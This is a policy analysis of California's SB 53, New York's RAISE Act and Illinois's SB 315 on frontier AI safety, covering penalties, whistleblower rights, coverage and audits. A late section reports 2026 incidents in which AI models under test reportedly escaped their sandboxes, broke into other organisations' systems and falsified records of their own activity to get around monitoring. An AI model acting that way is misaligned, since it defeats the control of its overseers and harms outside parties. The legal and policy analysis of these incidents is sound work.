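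Large developers face penalties for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or breaking their own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The business groups called $1 million excessive for a possible paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct mistakes. But $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter a company from a profitable release, though being sued by the state for breaking a published safety promise may worry it more.

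### Whistleblower rights

Because the law requires no inspections or audits, reports from employees are one of the few ways the state can learn that a published document is untrue. SB 53 gives the most protection to "covered employees", those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists and must report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to act.

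Other employees rely on an older California law that protects people who report legal violations. LawAI notes that SB 53 extends that law's reach by making it a violation to mislead the public about a safety framework. A sales employee can therefore report that the company skipped a test it had promised. But SB 53 does not protect the same employee for reporting a legal release they think is dangerous. Contractors are not covered, although companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models.

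It is unclear how many employees the whistleblower chapter covers. The chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft of model weights that causes only a loss of property. The coverage could be read broadly to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly to include only a small safety team. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide.

The San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed these rights. Earlier drafts had protected contractors, board members and all employees. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the paper that AI companies feared losing trade secrets and that some people might use broad protections unfairly. Senator Wiener told the paper he could not recall the details of the changes.

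The paper also reported that SB 53 protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. That exception makes up most of the new protection, and it requires reasonable cause rather than proof. The law also protects covered employees who report a violation of the act before anyone is hurt. But the paper is right that the threshold for predicted harm is high. A safety researcher who expects a model to contribute to 40 deaths has no protection under the catastrophic-risk provision, whereas federal aviation, car and rail laws protect workers who report any safety hazard.

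Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but LawAI points out that protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, a higher standard. An employee with an honest but poorly supported concern could use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them.

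Once an employee who sues shows that their report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The court can also order the company to stop while the case continues. It is less certain that a successful employee could recover damages. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticised the lack of compensatory and punitive damages, while LawAI assumes that damages are available and regards the state's $10,000 fine for retaliation as trivial. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* called the law imperfect but still the strongest protection in any state.

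### How many companies the law covers

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many developers SB 53 covers. CSIS used public estimates from the research group Epoch AI and found three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen others were between 10^25 and 10^26.

In January 2026, LawAI likewise counted only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as large. But the $500 million annual revenue test for large developers also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, also controls SpaceX, which earns far more than that, so xAI probably qualifies as large too.

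None of the three models Epoch identified is from Anthropic, but in 2025 the company told legislators that the bill would govern systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic".

Public counts may miss models because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use. Outsiders estimate it from clues such as a model's size or the number of chips, and they have particular trouble seeing how much goes into later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts. The law also applies from the start of training, when the public may not know the model exists. Epoch's count of three models is therefore better understood as a minimum.

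SB 53 doesn't require developers to register with the state or disclose their training compute. If a company publishes no framework, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

More models will probably cross the threshold. A legal commentary on JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. But training methods are improving, and the Reason Foundation reports that their efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when Newsom signed the law would need half as many by January 2027 and a quarter by May 2028. The law could then cover more companies while missing some models as capable as those it covered at first.

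### Enforcing companies' own promises

SB 53 makes companies keep their safety promises without setting a minimum for what they must promise. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), defends this approach as a response to uncertainty. If the state sets technical rules too early, it may lock in methods that don't work, but if it waits for better evidence, the public may suffer serious harm. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later rules. Two co-authors have ties to the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the expert group behind it and now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen has joined Cal OES.

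The Reason Foundation likes the law's narrowness for similar reasons. It thinks the law leaves room for experiment and lets legislators base future rules on risks that companies have found. Anthropic argued that without a legal requirement, companies under pressure from rivals might cut back on safety work and disclosure. It evidently decided that SB 53 was worth having despite its 2024 warning about laws based on disclosure alone.

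Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, makes the opposing case in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It calls SB 53 a good first step but objects that a company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk. This is slightly overstated. The statute defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that a document with no protocols does not comply. But a weak protocol probably would comply.

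ARI's other main criticisms are harder to answer. SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use, unless the company's own framework calls for it. And the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues describe government verification as half of the approach, but the statute provides little of it. The expert group that Newsom commissioned had warned that "transparency alone is insufficient".

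The law also encourages vague commitments. The attorney general can enforce specific ones, so a cautious company lawyer has reason to replace "we will" with "we may". Public scrutiny discourages this, since a company that weakens its framework has to publish a justification that customers, journalists and its own staff can read. Scrutiny probably works best on simple promises, such as not releasing a model without a certain test, but few readers will notice a change in how a company scores the test.

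ARI argued mainly against copying SB 53 into federal law, which Congress might take years to update. California can revise its laws every year, and it has begun to address some of the gaps. By mid-September 2026, Newsom had signed a bill on independent audits. He then ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his office's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

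## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York and Illinois both built on the text of California's SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates a state office to oversee frontier developers, and Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to hire outside auditors. New York's original bill was stricter and resembled California's vetoed SB 1047. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed much of it.

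### The bill New York's legislature passed

When Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act, he wrote that AI companies should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. An early Senate version, S 6953-A, covered all four. It required annual outside audits and protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported a serious risk, even if the company had broken no law.

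Legislators dropped the audits and the whistleblower terms before they passed the bill, so neither was part of the later bargain with Hochul. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) links the removal of the audits to concerns about their cost and effectiveness. Bores's office argued that the whistleblower terms mostly covered conduct already covered by New York's labor law. That law protects workers who reasonably believe that a practice is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it is of little use to staff in California, where most of the leading developers are based.

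The version that passed, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such training. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation if their own computing cost more than $5 million. Distillation uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, and developers often make their cheaper models this way.

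A developer would have had to publish a safety and security protocol before deploying a model and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The attorney general could have asked for the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

Under the strictest clause, a developer could not deploy a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The text did not make the ban depend on the developer's own assessment of the risk, so a court could have disagreed with a company that thought its model was safe. MultiState, however, describes the ban as applying when the developer determines that the risk is unreasonable. The bill's definition of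 "deploy" also included a company's own use of a model, except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. A developer could therefore have broken the law by running a dangerous model in its own business without releasing it.

### Hochul's changes

In her signing memo, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had first offered to replace the whole bill with a near-copy of SB 53. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that talks seemed to reach a stalemate before legislative leaders won some stronger terms.

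Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December 2025 in return for legislators' promise to amend it. She had used these agreements on about one bill in seven. No law obliges legislators to keep these promises, but MultiState knew of no legislature that had broken one. The Senate passed the amendment, S 8828, by 58 votes to 1 in January 2026, the Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026).

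The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it. On a literal reading, the stricter law, including its release ban, was in force for eight days before the amendment replaced it and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. Those eight days probably made no practical difference.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the final text, which differs from the June bill in nearly every important term.

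| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | Ban on deployment if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Distilled models | Included if compute cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
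| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Registration and fees | None | Required of large frontier developers |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audits; whistleblower terms | None | None |

The change from computing cost to revenue affects young companies most. Suppose a startup raises $2 billion, spends $150 million training a frontier model and earns $40 million a year. The June bill would have imposed every duty on it. The final law requires it to publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but not to have a safety framework. City & State New York notes that the cost test would also have covered developers in countries such as China, where developers' revenue is generally lower. The revenue test can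 also cover companies that the cost test would have missed. If a company with $600 million in revenue trains a model above 10^26 operations for $80 million, the final law covers it in full, but the June bill would not have covered it at all.

The sponsors presented the 72-hour reporting deadline as one of their main successes. It is much shorter than California's 15 days and can start earlier, because a New York developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if its investigation is unfinished. But the final law adopted California's narrow list of critical safety incidents. The June bill would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under the final law, as in California, a theft counts only if it results in death or injury.

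The RAISE Act also requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while SB 53 requires a description of how it "approaches" them. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference, though it might signal that the state expects more than a general description. The requirement for detail seems more useful, since it gives the attorney general an argument against a company that publishes a vague framework.

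The removal of the release ban was the greatest loss for supporters of the June bill. Hochul's complaint about specificity is partly justified here, because there was no agreed way to measure an unreasonable risk from an AI model. But courts apply reasonableness standards to new products, and the ban was the only part of the bill that directly prohibited a company from deploying a model. A developer that finds a catastrophic risk must now summarise its assessment when it releases the model, but can still release it unless its own framework forbids that.

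Bores said the final law proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The industry group Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), by contrast, welcomed the law for largely aligning New York's rules with California's.

### New York's oversight office

The amended act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office receives the incident reports and the confidential summaries on internal use, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

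Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew it every two years or when the facts change. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the previous five years. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year, which is small for a business of this size.

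The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which SB 53 did not provide for. If a well-known developer is missing from New York's list, journalists and the attorney general can ask why.

Registered developers pay for the office in "pro rata shares", though the act doesn't specify whether these are equal or based on size. Having its own income may help the office hire people who understand the reports. The office can also write rules without returning to the legislature. The act specifically mentions extra reporting requirements, such as information after an incident or copies of companies' frameworks. It doesn't expressly allow the office to set risk limits or stop a release, so the office could probably demand more disclosure but not different conduct.

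The attorney general still enforces the main duties and can seek penalties only from large frontier developers. Gluck's comparison also lists court orders among the remedies, but the penalty clause in S 8828 provides only for monetary penalties. The attorney general would have to rely on other state laws to ask a court to stop a violation.

Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such clause, and the organisation thinks the limit may help RAISE survive a claim that it unlawfully burdens interstate commerce. The limit exempts few commercial models, since any developer that serves New Yorkers is probably operating there.

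It is unclear how far DFS has got in setting up the office, which Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* described as "as-yet-unnamed". The law's duties begin on 1 January 2027 whether or not DFS has written rules, because the act permits rules but doesn't require them. Developers still need some things from the office, including a form for the disclosure statement and a way to submit reports.

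### What Illinois added to the California model

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It is the first US law to require independent third-party audits of frontier developers' safety practices. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), describes Illinois as going "a significant step further" than California and New York because of these audits.

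The rest of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is mostly similar to the California and New York laws. It uses the same definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, and the same ten subjects that a framework must cover. It follows New York on registration, fees and the 72-hour deadline, but developers must renew their registration every year and send incident reports to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

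Illinois's SB 315 gives whistleblowers more protection than the frontier laws in California and New York. It copies California's protection for staff who work on critical safety incidents. It also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of the act in good faith, an easier standard to meet than California's "reasonable cause". Location again limits the protection, since few employees of the leading developers are likely to work in Illinois.

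The act also stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models. It allows a developer to follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the whole Illinois act, whereas California allows this only for incident reports. But the federal rules must include equivalent independent audits, so a federal copy of SB 53 would not qualify.

Under the act, registration, release reports and incident reporting start on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

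### How the audit works

Every large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. For example, a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and the duty would begin that April.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires companies to publish and follow a framework, issue accurate release reports, send the state summaries on internal use, and avoid misleading statements about risk. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit doesn't cover them directly. An auditor would still look at incidents to some extent, because a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them.

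Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This phrase comes from financial auditing, where such standards cover how auditors plan their work, collect evidence and stay independent, but not how to test whether an AI model is safe.

In Illinois, a firm qualifies as an auditor if it has demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore meet this condition by having worked with outside specialists. The state doesn't license auditors or keep an approved list. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result.

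The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. For security, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are understandable for documents that describe how to steal a model or make a weapon, but they could make it harder for the auditor to keep evidence for its conclusions.

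The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement;
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority;
- the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed;
- the people involved, any conflicts of interest, and how the auditor managed them.

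The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

Even the state has no general right under the act to see the full report. If officials ask for access, the developer can still make the redactions the act allows for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The attorney general might get the rest through an investigation. New York's early bill would have let officials see everything except what federal law protected. Illinois's audit clause otherwise closely resembles that abandoned text, but adds rules on competence, pay and conflicts of interest.

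A large developer that fails to have an audit, breaks its own framework, misses an incident report or misleads the public faces a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. An unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation, but it could give the attorney general a starting point for a case.

### What an audit can and cannot establish

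The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move away from relying solely on documents that developers write about themselves. An Illinois auditor can compare a company's published summary of its safety tests with the full results, and might find that the summary left out a bad result. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to make that comparison. The auditor can also check whether a promised test took place before release, who approved the release, and whether the company installed the safeguards it described.

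This kind of audit can't show that a model is safe, because the company writes most of the standard it has to meet. Suppose one developer promises to have 20 biologists test each model and to delay release if the model helps them beyond a set level. If it uses only 15 for one release, the auditor records a deviation. A rival promises only to "consider biological risks" and holds a meeting about them. The rival could receive a cleaner report even though it did far less.

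Financial audits have a similar limit, since a clean opinion on a company's accounts doesn't mean the company is a good investment. But companies prepare their accounts under common rules, so investors can compare them. Frontier developers have no common rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous, so a reader can't safely rank developers by how many deviations their auditors find.

Audits could also strengthen the incentive that SB 53 already gives companies to keep their frameworks vague. The Illinois act offers some protection against this, because the auditor must assess internal controls in detail and check compliance with the whole section, which requires a framework to contain actual protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risk. An auditor could use these provisions to criticise an empty framework, though a lenient auditor could still accept it.

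The audit's timing is another weakness. Developers may release several models in a year, but the audit is annual and largely retrospective. If a company skips a test in February, the public might not learn of it until the following winter. The act sets no deadline for auditors to finish their reports, so the first ones could appear well after January 2028. The audit requirement may still change behaviour earlier, since staff who expect an outsider to ask for test records have a reason to run the tests and keep the records.

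### Whether enough auditors exist

Before Pritzker signed the bill, the technology firm Tech Jacks Solutions warned that the audit industry the act needs "doesn't yet exist at scale". The firm's post is weak evidence, but the warning is plausible because an auditor needs experience in both checking a large company's records and the safety of frontier models. Few organisations are likely to have both.

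The number of audits will be small, however. Public estimates identify only a few developers above the compute threshold, and even if there are 10 by 2028, Illinois will need 10 audits a year, which a few teams could manage. Accounting firms could supply the audit methods and hire technical specialists, as the act allows, and the delay until 2028 gives them about 18 months from signing to prepare.

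Finding independent auditors may be harder than finding enough of them. Many people who understand frontier safety have worked for the developers, hold shares in them or carry out paid tests for them. The act bans a "financial interest" between auditor and developer but doesn't define the term. A strict reading might exclude a testing group that earns much of its income from the developer, leaving auditors who know less about the technology, while a loose one would admit people with a strong reason to keep the developer happy. The act also lets developers change auditors each year, so a firm that writes a harsh report may lose the next contract.

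### Support and objections in Illinois

The bill had support from both parties. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), a post by a software vendor. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which he said governments made safer by "building safeguards" without banning them, the Daily Herald reported. Pritzker said the law made Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

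Cost helped remove audits from New York's bill and is a concern in Illinois too, but it is a weak objection for companies this large. Even a $5 million audit would be 1% of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies, and much less for the leading developers. The doubt about effectiveness is more serious, because a superficial audit could give the public false confidence.

Levi and colleagues raise a different concern, that the law adds to a patchwork of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead argues that a common model is emerging, since Illinois kept closely to the definitions and thresholds in the other two laws. No other state yet has a conflicting audit mandate, and California's independent verification scheme is voluntary.

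Some people who accept disclosure rules may think audits are premature. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Supporters of audits can reply that Illinois prescribes no safety technique, since the auditor mostly checks whether a company kept the promises it chose to make. They can also note that the expert group behind California's law recommended outside evaluation as well as disclosure.

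### Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts

Michigan (H.B. 4668) and Massachusetts (S. 2630) have considered comparable laws. The Michigan bill would set "requirements and safety standards for developers of certain artificial intelligence models", according to its title on LegiPlex. Neither bill had become law when CSIS compared state rules in June 2026, and the American Enterprise Institute's October report still listed only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted such laws.

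## The 2026 incidents that fell outside California's reporting rules

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident was the first real test of California's SB 53, which had been in force for almost seven months. State officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

### What the companies disclosed

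According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models left the test's isolated environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to do. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

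A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted material on a public website. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In September, Mission Local cited a Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) to the hijacking of a German website in May.

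California requires companies to disclose when hackers breach their data, but KQED points out that no similar rule requires AI developers to tell the public when their models carry out a hack. A developer's silence is therefore weak evidence that no such incident has occurred. When KQED published its story in July, Meta was among the companies that had reported no such incidents, but it disclosed one days later.

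Much of the independent evidence on the OpenAI case comes from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate. Their review covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that this left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

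### Applying SB 53's definition

Two of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury, and nobody reported either. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The models' conduct fits the law's description of catastrophic risk well, since they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no known loss came close to the required scale.

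The remaining kind of reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, requires no harm, and whether it applies here is less clear. The law excludes only deception that an evaluation was designed to bring out, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of the company. KQED, however, describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

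The outside review found that some agents had falsified records of their own activity, Mission Local reported. The state could argue that the models deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test naturally leads models to defeat security controls, including monitoring. It could also argue that a break-in at one company does not show a materially increased risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The statute doesn't define "materially increased", so both readings are possible.

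### The hearing on 10 August

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR and Redwood published their findings about two weeks later, so at the time of the hearing there was less public evidence that the models had concealed their activity.

Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to capture every security breach at AI companies. This limit is sensible for ordinary cybercrime. If criminals steal an AI company's customer list, other laws already apply, and the theft reveals nothing about the company's models. But in the Hugging Face case, the developer's own models carried out the attack, and one might expect a frontier safety law to cover that.

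Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's reporting thresholds when the law passed. She also said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Anyone can check whether a company has posted a safety framework, but it is much harder to find out whether its staff follow it, because the law provides for no inspections or audits.

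Even if the hack had qualified, OpenAI's report to Cal OES would have been confidential. New York's RAISE Act, had it been in force, would not have required a report either, because it uses much the same list of incidents.

### The attorney general's investigation

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. It can proceed even if the hack was not a critical safety incident, because he can also seek penalties if a large developer breaks its own framework, which must cover the internal use of models. If OpenAI promised a safeguard and left it out, that could be a violation even though nobody was hurt.

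Bonta can also pursue questions that the outside reviewers agreed not to examine, such as what OpenAI did after it noticed irregular activity in May. Members of Congress had already demanded key records from the company but had little success. If OpenAI's framework was vague about internal tests, however, the investigation might find poor practice but no breach of SB 53.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the hack

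Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because SB 1047 would have covered a model acting without a user's request if that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt, as in this case. A model breaking into one company unprompted is fairly good evidence that it could attack a more important target. OpenAI could have disputed the increased risk, but the evidence was against the company.

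It is less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. Calvin thought the bill would have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to take more precautions against loss of control. It required safeguards before training began, but its ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm exempted reasonable evaluation, and these models were being evaluated. A shutdown capability is also of limited use until someone notices the problem, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

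A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local, more modestly, that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy "by about two years". That seems plausible, since California returned in 2026 to audits and shutdown rules that its legislature had approved in 2024.

Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true here, because the law's annual review covers which models and developers fall under it, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. Legislators can amend that definition through ordinary legislation, but they did not do so before their session ended on 31 August. In July, Wiener had defended SB 53 to KQED as "meaningful and impactful", but added that the work was not finished.

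### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

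OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would very probably have met this definition. The case OpenAI had disclosed a day earlier might not have, because a model can escape and post something publicly without compromising another organisation's confidential information. The definition also would not clearly cover a model that sabotaged its developer's internal monitoring without reaching an outside company.

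OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. It then backed the New York and Illinois laws, and it calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Calvin wrote on X that this sounded like "normal federalism", but he welcomed the specific request. He thought it was helpful for OpenAI to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous even before its release.

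Critics suspected OpenAI of self-interest. The Next Web cites a Business Insider journalist who noted that the company could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and take credit for slowing them down. OpenAI may have had both motives, but its proposal would also have placed a real duty on it. Timing was the larger problem, because OpenAI made its request ten days before the session ended. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks.

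In early September, Wiener, New York's Alex Bores and Illinois's Daniel Didech called on the leading AI companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent verification. The appeal, published in a release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, placed no legal duty on the companies.

### What became law and what remains a proposal

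Since September, California has responded with two laws, an executive order, a set of recommendations and new bills. By early December, none of them had changed what a developer must report under SB 53.

| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Direct effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Signed in September | Law | May choose a review by a state-certified body |
| AB 1405 | Signed in September | Law | None; AI auditors must register |
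| Executive Order N-9-26 | 18 September | In force, for state agencies | None |
| State recommendations | 18 November | Advice | None |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Introduced 7 December | Bill | None unless enacted |

Lawmakers were already promoting the two bills on third-party assessment in June, before OpenAI's disclosure (Webster, 2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*), so the resulting laws were not written in response to the summer's incidents.

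SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify independent verification organizations, which review AI models and systems for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. Developers do not have to hire one, but a review could help them in later lawsuits. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a review is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability for harm. If a model helps someone commit a crime and the victim sues, the developer can show the court that a certified body examined the model. The court can still find the developer careless, for example because it ignored the reviewer's advice.

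Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to join a public registry and meet standards of independence and reporting. Moses dates this requirement to 2029. The registry may make it easier to identify auditors with conflicts of interest, but AB 1405 doesn't require any developer to have an audit. Both laws are optional for developers, so a careless one can ignore them. Illinois will require large developers to have audits from 2028.

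### Executive Order N-9-26

Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September. It cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. Under the order, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying verification organizations, and until 1 December 2027 to finish its first tasks on the auditor registry.

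A governor cannot rewrite a statute by executive order, so Newsom asked the agency to recommend changes by 16 November. It had to consult Cal OES and national experts and answer at least four questions about whether the following would be feasible and effective:

1. placing verification organizations inside large developers' labs to carry out regular audits and tests;
2. requiring independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
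3. requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
4. widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of losses of control, including the recent cases.

The fourth question addressed the gap exposed by the Hugging Face case. The first three revived ideas from SB 1047, though on-site verifiers would go further than the annual audit in that bill. CalMatters reported that Newsom had also raised the possibility of a special legislative session, where lawmakers could have acted on the recommendations before the next regular session.

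### The November recommendations

The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. It had consulted four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford. Governor of California summarised the main proposals:

- The state should set baseline safety standards, and companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
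- Companies should report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

State standards would be the largest departure from SB 53, which makes companies keep their own promises but sets no minimum. The September order had suggested checking companies' documents against standards that a verification organization judged adequate. Under the November proposal, the state would set the minimum. This would make it harder for a company to find a lenient verifier, but officials would have to decide how much testing is enough while the science is still changing.

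The power to order a shutdown would depend heavily on better incident reporting, since officials can't stop a dangerous test they don't know about. In the Hugging Face case, even OpenAI did not know at first that its models were responsible.

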